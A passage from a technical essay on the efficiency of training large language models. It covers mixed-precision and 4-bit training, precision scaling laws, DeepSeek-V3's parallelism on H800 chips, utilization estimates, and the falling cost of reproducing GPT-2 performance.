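|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, AlexNet | 56.77% | 56.93% |
| ImageNet accuracy, Inception v2 | 70.03% | 70.02% |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | 75.92% | 76.04% |
| Object detection, Multibox SSD (mean average precision) | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| English speech, character error rate | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Mandarin speech, character error rate | 15.82 | 15.01 |

The small differences on images are probably noise, since three FP32 runs with identical settings also gave noticeably different results in a separate translation test. Narang and colleagues suggested that storing numbers in half precision may act as a regularizer, discouraging the model from memorizing its training data, because error rates on speech were lower. But the speech runs, whose largest model had 215 million parameters, used older GPUs and only stored numbers in FP16, so they are weaker evidence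 about FP16 arithmetic. A language model with LSTM layers, trained on a billion words, diverged from its FP32 counterpart after 300,000 steps without scaling but matched it with a scaling factor of 128.

### Why the optimizer state does not shrink

With Adam, the method in the 2017 paper does not reduce the total memory needed for weights, gradients and optimizer state. Many people therefore misread the abstract's claim of nearly halved memory requirements when they take it to mean that a model twice as large will fit.

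| Bytes per parameter | All 32-bit | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the forward and backward passes | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy | 0 | 4 |
| Momentum and variance | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

The recipe saves 2 bytes per parameter on the weight and 2 on the gradient, but the master copy adds 4 bytes back, so the 7.5-billion-parameter model takes 120 GB with or without it. Narang and colleagues note that memory use for the weights alone rises by 50%. Their claim that total memory is roughly halved holds because activations took up most of the memory in their networks.

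In *Why does setting `--fp16 True` not save memory as expected?*, a Hugging Face forum user training a RoBERTa language model found that the largest batch that fit in memory was the same with and without FP16. According to the reply, the second copy of the weights can offset the memory saved by smaller activations. Software also differs in which numbers it stores at lower precision. Raschka notes that a basic setup often keeps the parameters in 32 bits and converts them only for selected operations.

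Lower precision mainly reduces activation memory and data movement. The 60 GB of activations in the GPT-2 example would take close to 120 GB in 32 bits. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model under plain data parallelism, each chip sends about 30 GB per step with 16-bit gradients, compared with 60 GB with 32-bit gradients.

Training in 4 bits doesn't change total memory much either. Nvidia's NVFP4 recipe keeps the master weights, gradients and optimizer state in FP32, which takes 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the 4-bit copies.

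### Faster arithmetic units

Narang and colleagues measured speedups of two to six times for individual operations on V100 GPUs when memory or arithmetic speed was the bottleneck. They left the speed of full training runs to future work. People usually credit these gains to hardware, because they depend on units that chip designers built for particular number formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the peak speed of matrix arithmetic, relative to BF16, for two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

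| Format | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 1 |
| MXFP8 | 2 | 2 |
| MXFP6 | 2 | 2 |
| MXFP4 and NVFP4 | 4 | 6 |

Six-bit numbers are no faster than 8-bit ones on these chips, so using fewer bits doesn't always increase speed. The relative peak speed for 4-bit formats rose from 4 to 6 between the two versions, with no change in the training method.

Software contributes by making training work in the faster format. When Nvidia's researchers put every linear layer (a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix) in FP4, training diverged. They had to keep about 15% of these layers in higher precision, which limits the speedup. If 15% of the arithmetic runs at BF16 speed and the rest at the 4-bit peak, the arithmetic overall runs 2.8 times as fast as in BF16 on a GB200 and 3.4 times as fast on a GB300. Real runs gain less because chips also spend time communicating and converting numbers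 between formats.

### Precision as lost parameters

The 2017 results suggest that 16-bit training reaches the same loss per FLOP as 32-bit training. With fewer bits, the loss rises. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a low-precision model behaves like a model with fewer parameters. They trained 465 small language models with 3 to 16 bits and replaced N in the scaling law with an effective parameter count:

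N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for weights, activations and attention. Each γ is a fitted constant that measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. With many bits, every factor is close to 1 and N_eff is close to N.

This law implies that when a laboratory can choose model size, data and precision together, the best precision is the same for a small run and a huge one. Write f(P) for the product of the three factors when every part uses P bits, so that N_eff = N × f(P). If training compute is proportional to N × D × P, a fixed compute budget fixes that product, which equals N_eff × D × P/f(P). The best precision minimizes P/f(P), because that leaves the largest product of effective parameters and tokens, and P/f(P) doesn't depend on the budget. Kumar and colleagues found that the best precision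 rises slowly with compute only when the model size is fixed. They warned that both the standard 16 bits and the race to below 4 bits may be suboptimal.

The main fits used models of at most 220 million parameters, with checks up to 1.7 billion, and the experiments rounded numbers only in the forward pass. Later work has revised the details. A better training method raises f(P) at low precision and so lowers the best P. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a method that trains stably even with 1-bit weights and activations, and found that 4 bits were the best choice. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports significant deviations from Kumar and colleagues' law. It adds separate terms for exponent bits, fraction bits and block size, and concludes that at low precision, training data beyond a certain amount makes the model worse.

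### Pre-training in four bits

DeepSeek-V3 used FP8 for much of its training in 2024, and 8-bit training is now common. The longest 4-bit training runs with published details come from Nvidia, which also sells the chips that support the 4-bit format NVFP4. Nvidia's recipe leaves some layers in higher precision and has three other parts.

Before computing the gradients for the weights, the software applies a random Hadamard transform to the inputs. This multiplies each group of 16 numbers by a matrix that spreads large values across the group, so a single outlier no longer makes its neighbours round to zero. For example, it turns one 16 and fifteen zeros into sixteen numbers that are each 4 or −4. The software transforms both factors of the matrix product, so the transforms cancel out.

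The recipe also gives each 16-by-16 block of weights a shared scale factor. The backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix, so with one-row blocks the same weight could round to different values in the forward and backward passes.

The software rounds gradients up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. A value of 2.2 has an 80% chance of becoming 2 and a 20% chance of becoming 3, so the average is correct. Always rounding to the nearest value would introduce a consistent bias. Nvidia tested these parts by removing them one at a time from a 12-billion-parameter run, and the loss got worse each time.

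| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B hybrid model (2025) | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% above an FP8 run, then just over 1.5% near the end |
| Nemotron 3 test model (2025) | 8 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.6% above BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 120 billion, 12 billion active | 25 trillion | A late switch to MXFP8 lowered the loss |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% above short BF16 continuations, on average |

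*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also reports a gap of under 1% for a smaller model with 3 billion active parameters (those that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token), so the gap seems to shrink as models grow.

Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely change. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 version, but did somewhat worse on programming. As a test, Nvidia switched everything in Super's training to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens and trained on 1.6 trillion more. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the loss improved but test scores did not, and that the final model used the NVFP4 recipe throughout.

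The figure for Ultra could understate the gap to a full BF16 run, because Nvidia did not train a second Ultra in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the company instead copied the partly trained model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on 74 billion more. Nvidia's earlier work had found that such a switch recovers much of the lost performance. But these copies started from weights produced by 4-bit training, and in the first two the gap was still growing, reaching 0.33% and 0.34%. In the third it fell to 0.03%, but the loss of both versions was rising by then.

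Ultra's training diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a change meant to speed up communication, which made the software sum the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Some of these gradients came from an auxiliary task with a weight of only 0.05, and they were lost in the larger sum because BF16 has only seven fraction bits. Going back to FP32 fixed the problem, as expected from the 2017 recipe. The cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens, is unknown. Switching to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit rounding was probably not sustaining the divergence. Nvidia avoided it by lowering the learning rate early and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

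Small gradients also still round to zero. By the end of Super's training, the gradient was exactly zero for 7% of its parameters. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, and switching back to BF16 returned the number to normal.

Other comparisons show how much the choice of 4-bit method matters. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens had a final loss 0.87% to 4.00% higher than with BF16, depending on the method. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter model over a trillion tokens of training and found that the ranking of methods settles only late, so short tests can expose severe instability but can't show which method is best for a long run.

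### A rounding error that more training does not remove

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the extra loss is permanent. In one example, a single weight has an ideal value of 1/4, but the forward pass must round it to 0 or 1. The gradient at 0 pushes the stored weight up until it rounds to 1, and the gradient at 1 pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 however long training lasts, so the average loss stays higher than if the weight always rounded to 0.

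They therefore add a constant loss term to the scaling law for each pass, which more parameters or data cannot reduce. On the larger models and longer runs held out for testing, the best earlier law had 1.6 to 11 times as much squared error as this one. The new law also reverses Kumar and colleagues' conclusion. Under it, the best precision rises with the compute budget, because the other parts of the loss shrink as a run grows and the constant part matters more. Kim and colleagues measure that budget in BF16-equivalent FLOP, dividing the operations in each format by its speed relative to BF16. If NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16, then under their law MXFP8 is better than NVFP4 for the forward pass above about 10²⁰ BF16-equivalent FLOP, and for both passes above about 5 × 10²².

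Ultra used about 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Even divided by three to adjust for running at three times BF16 speed, that is over 40 times the second threshold, so by this law Nvidia should have used 8 bits. But Kim and colleagues' largest run used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which puts the second threshold about 250 times beyond their data. Nvidia's shrinking gaps don't settle the matter either, since a gap can shrink for a while and then level off.

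Closing even a small gap in loss can take many more FLOP. In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, the irreducible error E is about 1.69, and the rest of the loss falls roughly as the 0.15 power of compute when a laboratory balances parameters and tokens. If a BF16 run reaches a loss of 2.00, a 4-bit run that ends 1% higher would need about 1.5 times the FLOP to match it, and one that ends 0.4% higher would need about 1.2 times. The compute-equivalent gain of 4-bit training would then be about 0.67 or 0.85. This rough estimate assumes that more training can remove the extra loss. Still, at the 3.4-fold speedup calculated for a GB300, even the run with the 1% gap would reach a loss of 2.00 in less than half the time that BF16 needs.

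## DeepSeek-V3: a sparse model trained on chips with limited interconnect

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its training combined 8-bit arithmetic with pipeline parallelism, optimizer-state sharding and selective recomputation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. In DeepSeek's own tests, it outperformed every other open model of the time.

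### Stored and active parameters

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, 257 small experts replace the single feed-forward block. One expert processes all tokens. For each token, a small component called the router scores the other 256 and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the outputs of all nine, weighting those of the eight chosen experts by their scores. The model stores 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Researchers call such models sparse rather than dense.

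In a dense model, the parameter count determines both training compute and memory. In DeepSeek-V3, which is sparse, compute depends on the 37 billion active parameters, but memory depends on all 671 billion because every expert has its own weights, gradients and optimizer state. The figures in the table are based on 16 bytes per parameter and 80 GB of memory per chip, the H800's capacity according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

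| Model | FLOP per token (6N) | Weights, gradients and optimizer state | Chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 37 billion parameters | 222 billion | 0.6 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 222 billion | 10.7 TB | 135 |
| Dense, 671 billion parameters | 4,026 billion | 10.7 TB | 135 |

V3 can therefore save FLOP only by storing 18 times as many parameters as each token uses. A laboratory with only eight chips' worth of memory could train the 37-billion-parameter dense model but not V3, although both need about the same amount of arithmetic.

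DeepSeek's memory use per parameter was a little different. It kept Adam's momentum and variance in 16 bits each and the master weights and gradients in 32 bits each, which makes 12 bytes. Its pipeline schedule also needed two working copies of the weights, which bring the total to 14 bytes if each copy uses 8 bits, or 16 bytes if each uses 16.

### Spreading the experts over 64 chips

DeepSeek divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline and used expert parallelism within each stage. It spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, four to a GPU. A complete set of experts occupied 16 × 64 = 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster had room for two sets. The routed experts contain about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, so each GPU held about 0.64 billion of them. DeepSeek also used the first stage of ZeRO, which shards the optimizer state for parameters that several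 GPUs share. ZeRO's first stage alone would have left 2.7 TB of weights and gradients on every GPU.

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token goes through four steps.

1. The router picks eight experts for it.
2. In the dispatch step, the token's GPU sends its activations to the GPUs that hold those experts.
3. The experts process the token along with tokens from other GPUs.
4. In the combine step, the results travel back, and the original GPU adds them up.

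If many tokens choose the same experts, the GPUs that hold them fall behind and the others wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when selecting experts. After every step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects which experts a token goes to but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

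DeepSeek says that this method produces better models than relying on the penalty alone. If so, the method not only keeps chips equally busy but also reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given performance, and a study of algorithmic progress could record that reduction.

### Slower links, and their effect on the model

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects GPUs within a server, from 900 to 400 GB per second. Nvidia also slowed 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. The H800 kept the H100's speed of about 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. In a comparison based on FLOP or peak FLOP/s, 2,048 H800s would therefore appear equal to 2,048 H100s.

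The slower links ruled out tensor parallelism for training. By the formula of Narayanan and colleagues, if eight chips shared each layer, each chip would communicate about 411 MB per layer for every text of 4,096 tokens. The links' 400 GB per second counts both directions, and DeepSeek achieved about 160 GB per second in each. At that speed, the transfers would take about 0.16 seconds over 61 layers. In the actual training run, eight chips needed about 0.33 seconds to train on a text of that length, so tensor parallelism could have made training take almost 50% longer. With the H100's links, training would have taken about 20% longer.

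The connections between servers were slower still, at 50 GB per second for each GPU. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A GPU sends the token once to each of these servers, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs there. Without the limit, a token might have to cross the slow network eight times. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as that network, so a token could use an average of 3.2 experts per server, or up to 13 in total, without taking longer to send.

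This restriction changes the model itself, because the router sometimes has to skip a high-scoring expert. Zhao and colleagues say they tested how it and their other techniques affect accuracy, but they give no separate figure for it. If the restriction did raise the loss, a study of FLOP efficiency would attribute the increase to the architecture, even though the cause was the chips' limited interconnect.

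DeepSeek also saved money on the network by connecting the servers through two layers of switches instead of the usual three, at an estimated $4,390 per connection compared with $7,500. Throughput was practically the same as with a more conventional two-layer arrangement. The design can connect 16,384 GPUs, but policy and regulatory constraints limited the company to just over 2,000.

### DualPipe

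Even with the limit of four servers, sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the computation. If the chips had waited for each transfer, they would have spent about half their time idle.

DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, has each chip process two micro-batches at once, one in its forward pass and one in its backward pass. While the tokens of one micro-batch move between chips, the chip computes attention or runs experts for the other. Like Qi and colleagues' schedule, DualPipe also splits the backward pass into two calculations, which makes idle time easier to fill. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the schedule can hide the transfers completely behind computation.

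DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, so each GPU holds one early and one late part of the model. It therefore needs two copies of the weights. With 16 stages, a GPU also stores the activations of up to 17 micro-batches, compared with 16 under 1F1B.

DualPipe also reduces the ordinary pipeline bubble, but hardly more than the memory-saving zero-bubble schedule does. If the forward pass and each half of the backward pass take one unit of time, and an overlapped forward and backward pass takes three, then by the report's formulas a 16-stage pipeline is idle for 45 units per batch under 1F1B, 15 under the zero-bubble schedule, and 14 under DualPipe. Under these assumptions, nearly all of DualPipe's advantage over the zero-bubble schedule comes from hiding communication.

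DeepSeek still reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks for moving data, which reduced the chip's capacity for arithmetic by about 15%. Zhao and colleagues also measured a pipeline bubble of 2.1 seconds in a 19.9-second training step, or about 10%.

This layout helps with one of V3's training objectives. DeepSeek added a small module that predicts the token after the next one, and found that training with it improves the main model. The module shares its input and output tables with the main model. DualPipe puts the first and last layers on the same GPU, so sharing them doesn't require an extra copy.

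### Saving memory and using 8 bits

DeepSeek did not need tensor parallelism to fit the model into memory either, because it reduced activation memory in other ways. V3's attention compresses part of the information about each token into a short vector and expands it when needed. The chips discard the expanded version after the forward pass and recompute it in the backward pass. They do the same with the outputs of normalization and of the activation function inside the experts. All of these take little arithmetic to recompute. The chips store many of the remaining activations in 8 bits.

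Most matrix multiplications also use 8-bit numbers (FP8), but attention, the router, normalization and the input and output layers keep higher precision. The H800 retains only about 14 bits when it adds up products of FP8 numbers, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running sum to 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. It also gives each group of 128 activations its own scale factor, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

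DeepSeek compared FP8 and BF16 training on two smaller models, with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, over roughly a trillion tokens. The difference in loss stayed below 0.25%, which the company considers within normal random variation. Even if the gap were real, the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that closing it at a loss of 2.00 would take only about 11% more FLOP, while FP8 multiplications run up to twice as fast as BF16 ones. But DeepSeek did not train the full V3 in BF16, so the gap at that scale is unknown.

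### Three ways to calculate utilization

V3's training compute was 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, which is 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds. Each GPU therefore performed about 343 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 35% of its BF16 peak and 17% of its FP8 peak.

The reported GPU-hours agree with the throughput that Zhao and colleagues measured, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. Their utilization figures, 38.9% and 43.7% of the BF16 peak, are higher than the estimate from the formula 6ND because they include attention, which 6ND leaves out. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so efficient software computes about half of all token pairs. The 38.9% figure includes only that half, while the 43.7%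 figure includes every pair, as Nvidia's Megatron software does.

| Work counted | FLOP per token | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 billion | 35% | 17% |
| With attention, necessary pairs only | 250 billion | 39% | 19% |
| With attention, all pairs | 280 billion | 44% | 22% |

With the necessary attention included, V3's training compute rises to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

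Most of the arithmetic ran in FP8 and some in BF16, so the fairest peak speed to use when calculating utilization lies between the two formats' peaks, probably closer to FP8's. V3's utilization looks similar to the 39% that Narayanan and colleagues reached on A100s in 2021 if it is measured against the BF16 peak. But the H800 can multiply twice as fast in FP8, and V3's training left much of that extra speed unused.

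GPU-hours determine the price of a run. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training cost $5.3 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The same FLOP could have cost nearly twice as much if no communication had overlapped with computation.

### Who gets the credit for a sparse model

Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts a compute-equivalent gain of 2. They took this figure from other studies as an approximate upper limit rather than measuring it, because routing and load balancing are difficult to reproduce in small models. One of those studies found slightly less than 2, another found substantially less, and a third found more but did not compare models at equal FLOP. Their analysis ends in 2023, and newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make the gain grow with scale, so 2 could be too low for V3.

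DeepSeek's comparison with Llama 3.1 looks far more favourable. V3 needs 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored higher in DeepSeek's tests. But the models also differ in training data, attention and other respects, so the tenfold difference in compute does not measure the gain from sparsity alone.

The analysis gives expert parallelism and DualPipe no multiplier because they don't change the FLOP count. Suppose the gain from sparsity is 2 and, as in V3, communication with the experts takes as long as the arithmetic. The table gives the time to reach the same loss, where 1 is the time for the sparse model's arithmetic.

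| | Communication not hidden | Communication hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 2 | 2 |
| Sparse model | 2 | 1 |

Using a sparse model and overlapping its communication with computation together halve the training time. The sparse model alone doesn't shorten training, because it halves the computation but leaves the chips idle for an equal time while they wait for tokens. The overlap alone doesn't speed up a dense model, which has no experts to send tokens to.

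There is no obvious way to divide this gain. If the change made second gets the credit, the answer depends on the order. Removing either change from the finished system doubles the time, so each seems to be worth a factor of 2, but multiplying those factors gives 4, twice the true gain. Averaging over both orders gives each change a factor of √2, or about 1.41, which is the Shapley value from game theory. That rule is consistent, but neither change produces a factor of 1.41 in any actual run.

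Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem with changes to the architecture and training recipe. When they reverted four changes to a modern transformer one at a time, the individual gains multiplied to 3.55, but reverting all four together showed a combined gain of only 1.33. They suggest that an old component might work worse in a modern transformer than it did in an older one because the other parts no longer suit it, and they compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. In their estimate of total progress, they scale down the individual gains to match the combined result.

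Counting FLOP avoids the problem for sparse models and DualPipe. The sparse model needs half the FLOP whether or not its communication is hidden, so it gets a factor of 2 and DualPipe gets a factor of 1, whichever comes first. These factors are correct for FLOP, but in the example, a laboratory that could not hide communication would have little reason to switch to a sparse model, and the FLOP saving would not change what it could train.

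DualPipe's share also depends on the hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, when a trained model generates text, one exchange with the experts takes at least 121 microseconds over DeepSeek's network. It would take under 7 microseconds on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs at 900 GB per second. If transfers during training sped up by the same factor of 18, training the sparse model in the table would take about 1.06 units of time without overlap, and hiding the communication would make it only about 6% faster.

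### What changed in DeepSeek-V4

The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is sparser than V3. It stores 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, a ratio of 33 to 1 compared with V3's 18 to 1. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, or three times V3's compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would need 25.6 TB of memory. The actual figure is probably lower because DeepSeek replaced Adam with Muon for most parameters, and Muon keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

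V4 has no limit on the number of servers a token can be sent to. DeepSeek redesigned the parallelism to keep training efficient without this limit, so V3 evidently needed it because of its training system, not its architecture.

The new software also hides communication in smaller pieces. It divides the experts into groups and starts computing a group as soon as that group's tokens have arrived, while tokens for the next group are still on their way. DeepSeek gives a simple rule for when this can work. For each expert that a token visits, the chip performs 6hd FLOP and transfers 3h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d the width of the expert. Communication can stay hidden as long as

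peak FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

For the larger V4 model, d is 3,072, so each GB per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 teraFLOP/s. A chip with the H800's peak FP8 speed would need about 320 GB per second, more than either of the H800's links provides, although real programs run below peak speed. In inference tests, the software was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without such overlap. DeepSeek gives no comparable figure for training.

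Because Muon updates whole matrices, DeepSeek also had to adapt ZeRO. For the parameters outside the experts, it assigns whole matrices to chips with a packing algorithm that gives each chip a similar load. This leaves some memory unused, usually less than 10%. When there are more data-parallel chips than the scheme can use, some of them repeat the same update, which takes extra arithmetic but saves memory. DeepSeek chose Muon for its faster convergence and stability.

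DeepSeek also had to change its training software to support a new kind of connection between layers. The connection carries four parallel streams of activations where an ordinary transformer has one, which takes more memory and increases traffic between pipeline stages. DeepSeek used selective recomputation, faster low-level code and a modified DualPipe to limit the extra time to 6.7% of an overlapped pipeline stage.

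Training was also less stable for V4 than for V3, which had needed no rollbacks. Sudden rises in the loss coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router seemed to make those values more extreme. DeepSeek made training more stable by having the router choose experts using weights from some steps earlier, while the rest of the model used current weights. Stale weights had been a drawback of PipeDream, but DeepSeek used them deliberately and reports no drop in performance. Choosing the experts in advance makes training take about 20% longer, so the software does it only for a while after the loss jumps.

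## The cost of reaching GPT-2 performance, 2019 to 2026

Methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 1, such as DualPipe, can still make a training run cheaper, so comparisons of price or training time at a fixed level of performance include the engineering gains that a FLOP count leaves out. The longest-running such comparison for language models uses GPT-2. OpenAI trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 per processor per hour.

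Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small open-source program for training chatbots. On 31 January 2026, he announced that nanochat could train a model that beats GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100 GPUs, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He called this a "600X cost reduction over 7 years", or about 2.5× a year. The comparison uses CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

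The 2019 cost depends on whether OpenAI used 32 Cloud TPU v3 chips or 32 devices with four chips each. The $8 hourly price was for a device, but Karpathy writes of 32 chips. If OpenAI used only 32 chips, the run cost about $10,800 and the reduction is closer to 150×. But Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives a reported cost of $256 an hour, which matches 32 devices at $8 each, so $43,000 is probably right.

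The price has fallen further since January. The table lists the records in nanochat's *Leaderboard* up to March 2026.

| Date | Hours | Main change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point | |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 8-bit arithmetic in most matrix multiplications | 1.04 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Larger batches | 1.05 |
| 3 March | 2.02 | New training text | 1.37 |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes found by an automated research program | 1.12 |

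Training for 1.80 hours on a $24-an-hour server cost about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 price. Switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, sped up training more than the other three changes combined. The clearest systems advance in the table is 8-bit arithmetic, which made each training step slightly less effective but sped up the steps enough to save time overall. Karpathy also enlarged the model for that record, so the 4% time saving can't be attributed to 8-bit arithmetic alone.

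CORE scores are noisy. Seven identical runs for the March 3 record scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's score. Small differences between records may therefore be partly due to chance.

### Splitting the 600×

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggested how the factor of 600 might divide up:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms, such as changes to the architecture and optimizer
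- 2.5× from what he calls optimizations, including parallelization, FlashAttention and lower precision
- 8× from better training data

These factors multiply to 600. The 6× comes from an Epoch AI estimate that FLOP per dollar grows by 30% a year. Byrnes guessed the rest to show that the total was compatible with his broader view, and he wrote that he had not checked the guess in detail.

Part of the guess can be checked, because a run's cost is its training compute divided by the chips' utilization and by their peak FLOP per dollar. Nanochat's January run used a reported 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For GPT-2, the table below uses assumed values of ten passes through about 10 billion tokens and 420 teraFLOP/s per TPU device.

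| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
| Utilization | 11% | 50% | 4.5 |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 589 |

The hardware factor is close to Byrnes's. His factors for learning algorithms and data multiply to 40, about twice the fall in training compute in the table, while his 2.5 for optimizations is about half the rise in utilization. But both figures in the table depend on how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data, which OpenAI never published. Epoch AI's database gives 12 as the most likely value and about 20 as the mean of its estimates. With 20 passes, the fall in compute becomes 42× and the rise in utilization 2.3×, close to Byrnes's 40 and 2.5. The available data can't separate the two factors more precisely, but their product, about 94,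 doesn't depend on the number of passes.

This accounting also doesn't separate the compute saved by better algorithms from the compute saved by better data. Nanochat's January run trained on educational web pages, which probably help more with tests of knowledge than with predicting ordinary text. The compute saved by better data could therefore be much smaller if the target were a given loss.

Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) makes a similar calculation for 2024, when Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, also on eight H100s. Gundlach attributed about 11× of the cost reduction since 2019 to hardware prices, 3× to fewer FLOP, and the remaining factor of about 2.25× to engineering. The hardware factor looks too high because it is based on an H100's peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Karpathy's run used 16-bit arithmetic, for which the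 peak is half that. With this correction, hardware accounts for about 5.5× and engineering for about 4.5×.

If that is right, most of the engineering gain came before 2024. Running a third of GPT-2's estimated compute in 24 hours on eight H100s requires about 44% utilization, so nanochat's 50% was a small improvement.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest run by Keller Jordan, gives finer evidence of the effect of individual changes. Entrants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a dataset of web text, using eight H100s. The target matches the loss of Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

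The rules in Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*, allow entrants to change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the length of the texts, but not the underlying stream of training tokens. Entrants must also repeat the run enough times to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target, so that no one can claim a record with one lucky run.

The first entry, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In June, Wang (2026) announced that a company called Recursive had reached 77.34 seconds, down from the previous best of 79.7 seconds, which would bring the total speedup to almost 35-fold.

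The table sorts nine of the early records by their main effect, judging from Jordan's descriptions.

| Change | Minutes before and after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer tokens or FLOP needed** | | |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 |
| New activation function, initialization and normalization | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Separate input and output tables | 12.0 → 10.8 | 1.11 |
| Extra connections between layers, and related changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 |
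| Extra embeddings in the attention layers | 4.66 → 4.41 | 1.06 |
| Tighter limit on the output scores | 3.57 → 3.40 | 1.05 |
| **Faster steps** | | |
| Muon's work divided among the GPUs | 15.2 → 13.1 | 1.16 |
| New version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 16-bit activations | 8.2 → 7.8 | 1.05 |

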